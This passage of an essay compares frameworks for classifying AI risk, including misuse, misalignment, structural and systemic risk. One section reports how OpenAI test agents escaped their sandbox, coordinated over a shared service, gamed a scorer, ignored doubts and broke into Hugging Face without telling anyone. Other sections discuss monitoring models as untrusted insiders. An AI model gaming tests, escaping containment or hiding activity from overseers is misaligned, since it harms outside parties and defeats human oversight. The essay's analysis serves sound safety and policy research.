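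The label matters much more for liability. Early in 2026 Illinois legislators considered a bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, that would have protected developers of the most advanced models from liability for "critical harms". These included cases where an AI system, acting without meaningful human intervention, killed or seriously injured at least 100 people through conduct that would be a crime if a human did it. A developer would lose the protection if it had caused the harm "intentionally or recklessly". It would also generally have to publish a safety protocol, follow it, and report on its tests.

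Under that bill, the company that ignored a warning could be liable for the 120 hospital deaths. The company that cancelled its tests might be protected if its own published protocol had not required them. Liability would then depend on whether a company had been reckless or only negligent, which would give companies some reason not to examine their products too closely. The bill limited this incentive by requiring the protocol to describe how the developer tested for foreseeable harm, but the developer would write the protocol.

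OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it, according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). OpenAI argued that the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while keeping the technology available to people and businesses. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that intent or recklessness is an unusual standard for companies engaged in highly dangerous activities, because their state of mind typically does not matter. She also thought intent would be very hard to prove where AI was involved. Under the usual rule she described, the company would be liable in all three versions of the hospital case.

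The state Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee on 22 May, the last action listed on the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page. On 6 July Governor JB Pritzker signed a different bill, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It requires large AI companies to write plans for reducing risk and to have independent audits every year, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. The audits apply to every large developer, whatever its motives. An auditor who found the safety staff's warning before the release could report it without deciding whether the deaths would count as an accident.

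## The gap left for AI systems that act against their developers

Byrnes and Bensinger, the legal scale, and Critch and Russell's questions all sort harms by what people wanted, knew or should have known, and leave out what the AI system knew. In the invented hospital case, the agent simply spread. It could instead have recognised that the hospitals' networks were off limits and entered them anyway because that was the quickest way to finish a repair.

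Nobody misused that agent, since its owners told it to repair faults and no criminal got hold of it. The case meets Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definition of an accident because nobody intended what the system did, but the word "accident" suggests a fault with no adversary behind it. CSET's 2021 report on AI accidents, for example, started from the observation that machine learning is "profoundly fragile" and can fail unpredictably. Fragile systems usually fail less often as engineers improve them, but a system that understands a rule and tries to get round it may get better at doing so as it becomes more capable.

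### Google DeepMind's four areas

In April 2025, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposed a division of AI risk that includes systems that act against their developers. Its authors include Dafoe, as well as Rohin Shah and Sebastian Farquhar, who had both replied to Krueger's complaint about the word "accident". The paper covers only harm serious enough to "significantly harm humanity", and it names four areas of risk.

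| Area | How the harm arises | What drives the risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Misuse** | A user deliberately instructs the AI to cause harm, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary |
| **Misalignment** | The AI knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent | The AI is an adversary |
| **Mistakes** | The AI causes harm in a few steps without knowing that it will | The real world is complex |
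| **Structural risks** | Many people, organisations or AI systems interact, and changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented the harm | Incentives, culture and similar pressures |

The old accident category is now split into mistakes, such as the Uber car's misreading of Herzberg's path, and misalignment, as in the reward-tampering system Karnofsky imagined. The definition of structural risk keeps the 2019 test but adds AI systems to the list of actors whose behaviour one might change.

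The DeepMind researchers grouped risks by the remedies they require. Against misuse, a developer tries to keep dangerous abilities away from bad actors. It protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, trains the model to refuse harmful requests, limits some abilities to vetted users, and watches for abuse. Most of these measures help little if the model itself is the problem, so the researchers proposed two further lines of defence. The developer first tries to train a model that pursues the right goals, using other AI systems to help people judge work they could not assess alone. It then assumes that the training may have failed and treats the model as an "untrusted insider", like an employee who might be disloyal, by restricting what it can reach and monitoring what it does.

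"Knowingly" has a very broad meaning here. It covers a model with an instinctive bias picked up in training, and one that training has led to believe that its developer is wrong and a harmful action is good. The model need not hide anything. This breadth makes misalignment hard to distinguish from mistakes. DeepMind's example of a mistake is an agent that runs a power grid and burns out a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. If the agent had overloaded the line because its training rewarded it for ignoring maintenance notices, that might count as an instinctive bias and therefore as misalignment. Better information would help the ignorant agent, but the biased one would need retraining.

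The researchers wrote that their scheme "is not a categorization", because the areas can overlap and do not cover everything. For instance, a misaligned system might persuade a criminal to help it steal its own weights, which would be both misuse and misalignment. In such cases, the researchers would use the remedies for both.

The researchers left mistakes out of the rest of the paper because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, works well when there is no adversary. These methods have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and the researchers expected them to work about as well on AI. They also suggested keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, checking its actions before they take effect, and releasing it in stages. The methods may work less well on AI because thousands of copies of one model could make the same mistake on the same day, whereas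 people make mistakes separately. Releasing a model in stages partly addresses this, since the mistake might show up while there are still few copies.

The researchers excluded structural risks for a different reason. They called them a much bigger category, in which each risk may need its own remedy, often one that requires new norms or institutions that a single developer cannot create. This reason, unlike Karnofsky's for setting aside his "other risks", is about who can reduce the risk and leaves open how large it is. The researchers thought their technical work would still help a little, because if developers can train a model to follow any chosen standard, governments can set standards too vague to write as computer code.

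### Misalignment as an engineering failure

It is still reasonable to call misalignment an accident. A cleverer version of Amodei and colleagues' cleaning robot might switch off its cameras knowing that its owner would object, but the fault would still lie in its design, and a more careful engineer might have prevented it. Calling the robot an adversary could even help its maker avoid blame by making the company look like a victim of its own product.

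DeepMind's scheme is compatible with most of this, since its first line of defence is better training. The disagreement is about what should count as evidence of safety. A bridge does not behave differently in a load test because someone is watching. But if a model can tell a test from real use, and has a reason to look good in tests, passing them is weaker evidence that it is safe. A developer who treats misalignment as an ordinary fault may therefore stop once the model passes its tests, while one who treats a misaligned model as an adversary will keep restricting and monitoring it.

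### Obedience and misuse

Training an AI to follow instructions more faithfully also makes it more useful to people with bad intentions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, called this the AGI alignment dilemma. A misaligned AGI might try to take control from humanity, because power and resources are useful for almost any goal. An aligned AGI would pursue the goals of the people in charge of it, and those people might use it to take control themselves, which they could not do with a system that didn't reliably do what they wanted.

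Suppose a criminal's plan has five steps and an AI system carries out each one correctly 60 per cent of the time. The plan works about 8 per cent of the time. If better training raises the rate for each step to 95 per cent, the plan works about 77 per cent of the time, and the same improvement would help an honest customer just as much.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung considered two objections to their concern about misaligned AGI. An AI might have more direct ways to reach its goal than gathering power, and it might act on a collection of habits instead of pursuing one goal consistently. They replied that a capable system could do both, using the direct methods and gathering power, and that training tends to select useful habits, which may include gathering power. They claimed only that the argument deserves to be taken seriously.

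They concluded that the problem is a trade-off that varies with circumstances, not a strict dilemma. They argued that some ways of aligning AI need not increase misuse, but that many current techniques plausibly do. They put most of their hope in governance, along with technical measures such as limiting what a system can do even if it is disloyal.

The tension between preventing misalignment and preventing misuse depends partly on whose wishes the AI follows. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung roughly define an aligned system as one that tries to do what its designers or users want. DeepMind measures alignment against the developer's intent, and a model that is loyal to a developer who forbids hacking will refuse to help a customer hack. Better alignment can therefore reduce both misalignment and misuse by customers. It doesn't protect against a developer, or a government that controls one, that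 wants to seize power. DeepMind's four areas don't cover that case, because DeepMind defines misuse as acting against the developer's intent, and an AI that faithfully helped its own developer seize power would be neither misused nor misaligned.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during an internal test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its longer technical report describe what happened. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software, which helps OpenAI decide what safeguards the model needs before release. To see the models' full ability, OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it puts on its products. Each agent was supposed to work alone inside an isolated virtual computer.

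The agents began bypassing that isolation in May, while OpenAI was training the research model that later led the attack. An agent that needed a file left a note in a shared service that supplied software, in case another agent had it. Other agents found the notes and added their own. Agents also found a way on to the internet, and by late May an internal team had seen signs of both the notes and the internet access. On 27 June, according to OpenAI's technical report, a security alert led staff to agents using the service as a message board, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.

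In early July the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about, rebuilt the service and restarted its tests on 7 July. By the next day agents had found new ways to leave messages and reach the internet. They broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. On 19 July they took control of part of OpenAI's own research network, and the company noticed the same day. The software developer Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the company learned it was responsible when it asked for login credentials to be cancelled and was told they already had been.

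OpenAI let outside researchers investigate the agents' motives. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at the company on behalf of METR and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 records of what individual agents did, including their chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. About 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent were copies of the research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released.

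Many of the agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym told each agent to attack a program through one particular flaw, and METR's team reported that the flaw is useless to an attacker in an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the programs. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as any other to be discussed there.

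The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check how they had found each answer and fail them for cheating. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how answers were found, so the agents could have passed with the ones they already had.

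Wijk and colleagues found that agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. A few refused. Some considered telling a human, but none did. The records don't support early reports that made the agents sound harmless, such as Fortune (2026), which told readers that the AI didn't know it was hacking and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

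This is close to what DeepMind meant by knowingly acting against the developer's intent. The main doubt is whether the written reasoning reflects what went on inside the model, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call an important uncertainty in such cases. The agents did put great effort into hiding their cheating from the scorer, which at least fits what they wrote. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to deceive people. The attack was also far less harmful than the disasters DeepMind's scheme is about.

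### What each category would blame

| Category | What it would blame | What it would recommend |
|---|---|---|
| **Misuse** | Perhaps nobody, since OpenAI asked for hacking only inside the test | Filters that block dangerous cyber activity |
| **Accident, in the 2019 sense** | Staff who set impossible tasks, let agents share a service and did not act on warnings | Repair the tests, isolate the agents properly, act on alerts sooner |
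| **Misalignment** | Habits that training had rewarded | Reward agents for stopping, monitor their reasoning, restrict their access |
| **Mistakes** | The agents' false belief about the scorer | Give agents better information |
| **Structural risk** | Agents' incentives to work together, and whatever pressures developers share | Controls on groups of agents, rules and investigations that cover every developer |

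A lot of evidence supports the accident reading. In its technical report, OpenAI called the agents' actions "unintended" and a by-product of their attempts to solve the test. The agents had learned some of this behaviour in training. One agent, asked to rebuild a piece of software without seeing the original, broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it. It received a high score, which made similar behaviour more likely. Amodei and colleagues described this kind of reward problem in 2016. OpenAI also found that its models' tendency to break into systems during the test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that come with ChatGPT. That suggests a fault that depends heavily on how engineers set up the model.

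There was human carelessness too. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several signs and failed to act on them. If the staff on call on 27 June had stopped the test and found out what the agents were doing, the attack might never have happened. So one person's decision could have greatly reduced the risk, as in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account of an accident.

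But the accident reading doesn't explain what happened between 5 and 8 July. OpenAI found a hole, closed it and started again, and within about a day the agents had made another. An ordinary fault stays repaired, but agents that pursue a goal persistently may look for another way through, even without malice. Engineers who expect this will set up several independent barriers and watch for attempts to get past them. Those who expect a fault will repair it and carry on, as OpenAI did on 7 July. I think this is the best argument for a separate misalignment category.

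The incident also supports DeepMind's warning that its areas of risk overlap. OpenAI ran the test largely to measure the danger of misuse, so it switched off filters meant to stop customers from using its models for cyberattacks. Wijk and colleagues thought it likely that those filters would have blocked many of the agents' actions. A safeguard against misuse would therefore have limited a case of misalignment, and removing it to measure misuse helped cause that case. Obedience also caused trouble. One agent hesitated because its instructions did not cover an attack on an outside company, but when another agent wrote "GO" on the message board and set a deadline, the first treated this as authorisation. OpenAI is now trying to teach its models to distrust instructions from anyone without the authority to give them.

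By DeepMind's definition, the attack was not also a structural risk, because changing one system's alignment or its safety controls could probably have prevented it. Almost all of the 700 agents were copies of one model, so retraining that model would have changed them all at once. OpenAI also concluded that the monitoring system it had in place by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running in July. The attack could count as structural if each agent were treated as a separate system, because changing one would have made little difference when others were finding the same methods and agents encouraged one another.

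The structural perspective is more useful for explaining why similar things keep happening. The technical report called the incident an "outlier" caused by a rare combination of events. Yet METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Nobody knows how many agents behaved well, so the count can't show how common the behaviour is, but it does make a purely local explanation less likely. METR wants developers to track such incidents, and outsiders to lead or review the investigation of the worst ones. One of the three investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot", perhaps the last.

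### An attacker that is not a person

Cold War strategists assumed that a person would decide to launch every attack. Wohlstetter's Soviet planner compares the risk of attacking with the risk of waiting, and Schelling's frightened commander decides whether to believe his radar. Deterrence depends on being able to threaten, reassure or persuade such people.

Some of the strategists' reasoning also applies to AI agents. Wohlstetter pointed out that a threat deters only if the threatened party can bear not to act. An agent given an impossible task was going to fail anyway, so the threat of being failed for cheating gave it no reason to stop and a strong reason to hide the cheating. Its search for a way to do so led to Hugging Face. OpenAI plans to address this by rewarding agents that recognise a broken task and stop, which resembles George's advice to leave an opponent a way out.

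The closest parallel in the strategic literature is an officer who attacks without orders, like the general in *Red Alert*. Strategists classified his attack as accidental war because they took his government's point of view, although the people he bombed would have seen it as an attack. Willison's phrase "accidental attack" combines the same two points of view, since the break-in was an accident for OpenAI and an attack on Hugging Face.

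Governments guard against a disobedient officer by requiring two people to agree before a weapon can be fired. If each has a one in a thousand chance of going wrong, and they are independent, the chance that both do is one in a million. Two copies of the same model may go wrong for the same reason, in which case the chance could stay close to one in a thousand. Some agents on the message board refused to take part, but most gave way to the same argument. Wijk and colleagues had a related difficulty, because they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse far more material than three people could read, and copies of that model had joined the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

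An attack that no person ordered is also hard to explain to the victim. OpenAI warned other organisations not to assume that a sophisticated cyberattack needs continuous human direction. If the victim had been another country's military network, its government would probably have suspected a hostile state, as in the cybersecurity dilemma. A hotline works when the government being called knows what has happened and can say so, but from 11 to 20 July nobody at OpenAI knew that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

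## Diffuse social harms and the change from "structural" to "systemic" risk

Some harms from AI may build up over years, with no single event to investigate. The attack on Hugging Face, by contrast, lasted three days, and investigators could afterwards count the agents that took part. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mentioned a few gradual harms in 2019, such as job losses and markets moving towards monopoly, but wrote mostly about war. Dafoe discussed such harms at much greater length the following year. Since then, several compilers of AI risk lists have kept a third category for them, renamed it from "structural" to "systemic", and left out war and competition between developers.

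### Dafoe's wider version

In his 2020 essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, Dafoe compared AI with the combustion engine, which affected war but also led to sprawling suburbs and a warmer climate. Families bought cars so they could live further out, builders put up houses where cars could reach, and no driver or car maker could have stopped the process alone. Dafoe thought technology often does harm this way because its effects are diffuse, uncertain and slow to appear, which makes it hard to write contracts about them in advance.

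This wider view also affects who should work on the problem. Someone who expects one superintelligent machine to appear suddenly will concentrate on the few laboratories likely to build it, while someone who thinks of AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or steam power, will expect danger from many directions and want help from social scientists and policymakers as well as engineers.

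Dafoe thought AI could make the world both more unequal and less democratic. It could replace workers, let a few firms win global markets, and make surveillance cheap enough for a government to watch everybody. At the extreme, a totalitarian government might become impossible to remove. In a chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, Dafoe explained how inequality and the loss of democracy are connected. Workers and liberal institutions have benefited from the past two centuries of technology, but arguably only because the new economies and armies needed them. If a government can run its factories and police with machines, it has less reason to fear a strike.

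Dafoe also worried that democracies unable to deliberate competently would handle AI badly. Social media had arguably made political communities more polarised and less attached to agreed facts, and hostile states were trying to exploit this. In 2020, he did not think that mass manipulation through psychological profiling was possible yet.

The last of these harms, which Dafoe called value erosion, extends the argument about races from safety to anything else people value that puts a competitor at a disadvantage to protect. Suppose two companies sell similar AI assistants, and recording everything users do makes an assistant slightly better. If customers notice the quality more than the recording, the company that protects their privacy will lose business until it starts recording too. Dafoe's other examples of values at risk include relative equality and markets without monopolies. In the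 handbook chapter he called value erosion a structural risk, and warned that in the long run competition could pull humanity's future towards whatever competes best, whether or not it is good.

Value erosion is hard to test, because competition also gives people things they value, and some companies sell privacy as a feature. The claim is most plausible where customers cannot see what they are losing or no law protects it. Dafoe's argument also does not require each of these harms to be a catastrophe, because he treated them partly as risk factors. He compared them to smoking, since persuading people not to smoke can save more lives than better chemotherapy. An unequal and badly informed society may survive, but it will probably be worse at preventing a war or controlling a dangerous machine.

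### Systemic risk in the International AI Safety Reports

Governments that met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, for the first international summit on AI safety, agreed to support a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and 96 experts contributed to the first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025). It covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can do many different tasks, and divides the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes fake content, manipulation of public opinion, and cyber, biological and chemical attacks. Malfunctions include unreliable answers, bias, and loss of control, in which AI systems escape human control with no clear way to regain it. There are six systemic risks:

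- disruption of the labour market
- a divide between the few countries that can develop advanced AI and the rest
- market concentration and single points of failure
- damage to the environment
- loss of privacy
- copyright infringement

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2025) does not include war or strategic stability among its systemic risks, and it leaves military uses such as autonomous weapons to "other fora". It discusses races between developers in its chapter on managing risk, as a reason why companies and governments may spend too little on safety. The interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), also separated "cross-cutting risk factors", which make several risks more likely or worse, from the risks themselves.

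*The AI Risk Spectrum* treats races similarly. Its three categories are misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, and it moves race dynamics, indifferent companies and coordination failures to a list of "risk amplifiers". Accidents are also on that list, so one of the two original categories of AI risk has become something that makes other risks worse. This fits Clarke's view that structure is a way of looking at any risk, but a reader who reads only the three categories may miss race dynamics.

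The definitions partly explain why war and races dropped out. The systemic risks in the international reports come from the widespread use of AI. But a government might attack a rival's laboratory to prevent it from building AGI, or a company might rush its tests, before anybody has used the system. Both can be structural, but neither comes from widespread use. Conversely, some systemic risks do not meet the 2019 test. If a chatbot reveals a customer's bank details, its developer can usually prevent it from happening again without waiting for anybody else to act.

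"Systemic" also has a narrower meaning in finance, usually the danger that one bank's failure will spread to others. Single points of failure come closest to this. Suppose 100 hospitals each choose an AI system, and every system on the market has a 1 per cent chance a year of a serious fault. On average one hospital a year will be affected, whether they all buy the same system or spread their purchases over ten. But if they all use the same one, there is a 1 per cent chance each year that all 100 will be affected at once. Each hospital may have sensibly bought the best product, and one that switched to another supplier would hardly change the danger to the rest. Bengio reported that researchers had no established method for estimating how such a failure would spread.

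The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February, lists only two systemic risks, labour market impacts and risks to human autonomy. Early evidence showed no effect on overall employment but some decline in demand for early-career workers in AI-exposed occupations such as writing. The autonomy heading is new and covers people who think less critically because they rely on AI or trust its answers too readily, and the small share of AI companion app users who become lonelier and less sociable.

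*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) criticized the first edition for not reflecting more broadly on whether its lists of risks were complete or how the contributors had negotiated them. In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues explained that they had narrowed the subject to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, where the evidence is thinnest, and pointed to a new United Nations scientific panel for broader concerns. They acknowledged that this removed issues such as bias, the environment, privacy and copyright. Market concentration and the divide between countries also lost their headings. India's technology minister still wrote in his foreword that the report reviews the concentration of power, but no heading in its chapter on risks mentions it.

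### The same word in European law

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, uses "systemic risk" in another sense, to mean the large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose models could do, for example to public health, safety or fundamental rights. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its developer must then test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A voluntary code of practice, published in 2025 to help developers comply, lists four systemic risks for them to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

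In the international reports, all four come under malicious use or malfunctions. If a terrorist used one very powerful model to design a virus, a European official could call it a systemic risk, but Bengio and colleagues would call it malicious use. If dozens of small models together put a country's translators out of work, Bengio and colleagues would probably call it a systemic risk and the official probably would not, since the models might all be too weak for the European rules to apply. Bengio and colleagues warn readers about this difference in a footnote to the 2026 edition.

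The European meaning has a practical advantage, because a regulator who uses it knows which company to ask. There was no such company in Dafoe's examples of suburbs and climate change. A law that places duties on each model's developer can help against dangerous models, but it is a weak tool against harm that many ordinary models cause together.

### The MIT repository

By March 2026 *The AI risk repository*, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland maintain, contained 1,725 descriptions of risk from 74 documents. The researchers classified risks by cause, attributing 42 per cent of those they coded to AI systems and 38 per cent to human decisions. They put the rest in an "other" group for unclear cases and those in which people and AI interact. A race between companies does not fit these categories well, because it consists of many people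 responding to one another's decisions, and the researchers acknowledge that their scheme simplifies such cases.

Their second classification, by type of harm, has seven domains and 24 subdomains. Competitive dynamics is a subdomain of socioeconomic and environmental harm, alongside power centralisation, inequality, governance failure and the pollution that AI causes. The repository defines competitive dynamics as a race among developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. It therefore classifies a race as a kind of harm, although on this definition a race does damage mostly through the unsafe systems, which have their own subdomains.

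The researchers started from an existing list of risks from language models and added risks that did not fit it. Competition was one of the most common additions. None of the 24 subdomains covers war between great powers or nuclear stability, probably because the original list was about language models. Autonomous weapons come under malicious actors and misuse.

| Harm | 2025 international report | 2026 international report | MIT repository |
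|---|---|---|---|
| **Lost jobs** | Systemic risk | Systemic risk | Subdomain on inequality and work |
| **Biased decisions** | Malfunction | Outside its scope | Domain on discrimination |
| **Concentrated power** | Partly, under market concentration | No heading | Subdomain, shared with unequal benefits |
| **Races between developers** | Obstacle to managing risk | Obstacle to managing risk | Subdomain |
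| **War between great powers** | No heading | No heading | No subdomain |
| **Benefits forgone** | Outside its scope | No heading | No subdomain |

### How 272 experts ranked the risks

The repository does not rate how likely or how serious each risk is. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries on both questions for the repository's 24 subdomains. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their answers. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

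For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this once on the assumption that governments and organisations would carry on as they were, and once on the assumption that they would take pragmatic, cost-effective measures. The five risks with the highest average severity if nothing changed were:

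| Risk | Average severity, out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous capabilities** | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| **Competitive dynamics** | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| **Weapons and cyberattacks** | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| **Power centralisation** | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| **False information** | 3.44 | 12.8% | At least 5% |

If nothing changed, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. Even with pragmatic measures, no risk fell below 5 per cent.

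These percentages are much less precise than they look. A loss of $100 billion is about a thousandth of annual world output, so a "catastrophe" on this scale could be a serious but ordinary economic setback. Most forecasting tournaments have asked about far worse events, and Saeri and colleagues cite estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030 for a threshold of 800 million deaths. Experts who volunteer for a survey of AI risk may also worry about it more than their colleagues do. The percentages also cannot be combined, because the risks overlap and often have the same causes. A race that led a company to release a dangerous model, for example, could count under both competition and dangerous capabilities. If the risks were independent, eighteen of them at 10 per cent each would make at least one catastrophe about 85 per cent likely.

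The ranking is more useful than the percentages. The experts put competition between developers level with weapons and cyberattacks, though the international reports treat it as a complication in managing risk. They estimated that pragmatic measures would cut the chance of a catastrophe from competition by more than half, which fits the claim that such problems need collective remedies. But the experts may have imagined quite different measures, and risks that start high have further to fall. Competition was also outside the top five when all the experts, whatever their speciality, chose the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 27 per cent, followed by power centralisation with 24 per cent.

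The experts thought users and the general public were the most vulnerable to these risks, and gave the main responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues pointed out that competition can weaken both groups at once. A developer that takes precautions may fall behind, so it has a reason to press the government for weaker rules.

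### Harms that the lists miss or blur

Some harms come from lawful AI that does what its owner wants. Suppose a company buys software to screen job applications. Its recruiters used to reject 8 per cent of qualified applicants by mistake, whatever group they belonged to. The software wrongly rejects 5 per cent of qualified applicants from the majority and 15 per cent from a minority that makes up a tenth of the qualified pool. Out of 10,000 qualified people, wrongful rejections fall from 800 to 600, which is what the company wanted, but wrongful rejections of minority applicants rise from 80 to 150.

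The 2025 international report would class this case as bias, which it counts as a malfunction. That label suggests a fault for an engineer to repair, but the software did the job its buyer set, and the buyer may not want to pay for a different system. The remedy might be a law against discrimination, or a rule that the buyer must check the results for each group. The 2026 report has no heading for bias, so it has no category for this case. The MIT repository does cover it, under unfair discrimination and unequal performance, so this is a gap in the shorter lists.

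Lawful AI can also hurt people before anyone uses it. Technology firms outsource much of the collection and labelling of training data to workers in poorer countries, a practice called ghost work. Bengio reported that some of these workers see so much graphic material that they develop post-traumatic stress, and that the firms involved move between countries in search of cheaper labour. This subject was part of the section on the divide between countries, a heading that disappeared in 2026. Kilian's "antecedent structural causes" or the 2019 test would still have included it, since a single company that paid its labellers more might lose contracts.

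Power can become concentrated in several ways, but the lists tend to show only one. An official who uses AI to rig an election is a clear case of misuse. A developer that uses its own obedient AI to seize power falls outside Google DeepMind's four areas. Power can also build up without anyone planning it, because developing a model is expensive and running it is cheap. If a model costs $200 million to develop, a company with 100 million customers can recover the cost at $2 each, while a rival with 5 million customers needs $40. The larger company also collects more customer data, which it can use to improve its next model. Three companies already controlled 67 per cent of the world's cloud computing, according to Bengio.

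Market concentration is the part of power centralisation that economists know best, but a company can have great political influence without a monopoly, and a government can gain power from AI that it buys from many suppliers. The repository's subdomain is broader, but it combines power with the unfair distribution of benefits, and the two need different remedies. A government could tax a dominant AI company heavily and share out the money while becoming dangerously dependent on the company. One of the Delphi experts called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that develop AI are also best placed to benefit from it.

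All of these lists leave out benefits that are never realised. Dafoe wrote in 2020 that the structural conditions that cause harm can also prevent a technology's benefits. Suppose a new AI tool would bring customers and companies a gain of 100 but cost a group of workers 30. If the winners paid the workers 40, everybody would be better off. But the workers have no guarantee that the winners will still pay once the tool is in place, a commitment problem like the one Fearon described between states. If the workers are strong enough, they may block the tool, and society loses a net gain of 70. Dafoe observed that people often cannot tell in advance who will bear such costs, which makes them hard to insure against.

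The 2025 report acknowledges the omission and states that policymakers have to consider benefits as well as risks. But a list of harms makes every delay look harmless. If a cautious rule keeps a useful medical system off the market for a year, nobody will count the patients it would have helped as victims. The Delphi study has a similar limit, because the researchers did not ask about the downsides of the remedies.

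### What a short list is for

The usual reply to complaints like these is that nobody can act on a list of everything. The documents in the MIT repository covered an average of 8 of its 24 subdomains, and the researchers found that many lists cover more by letting their categories overlap, while others stay simple by leaving things out. *The AI Risk Spectrum* uses its categories to identify where to intervene. On this view, a harm should have its own category only if it needs its own remedy. For example, adding "benefits forgone" to a laboratory's safety plan would give its engineers nothing new to do, and its managers could use it to justify rushing.

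This is a good defence of a list that a company writes for itself, such as Google DeepMind's. It is weaker for a document that governments commission to inform their own decisions, because governments control competition law, labour law and arms agreements. The number of headings matters less to governments than whether somebody else is covering the topics left out.

The 2026 report partly meets this condition by referring its readers to the United Nations panel. That works for privacy, bias and the environment, but not for war, because the General Assembly limited the panel to non-military matters. The international reports also leave military uses to others. Diplomats and defence ministries do discuss autonomous weapons and human control over nuclear launches. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe started by asking whether ordinary advances in AI could make two careful governments more afraid of each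 other, and that question is only partly about weapons. A government that built its register of AI risks from these lists would have to add it.
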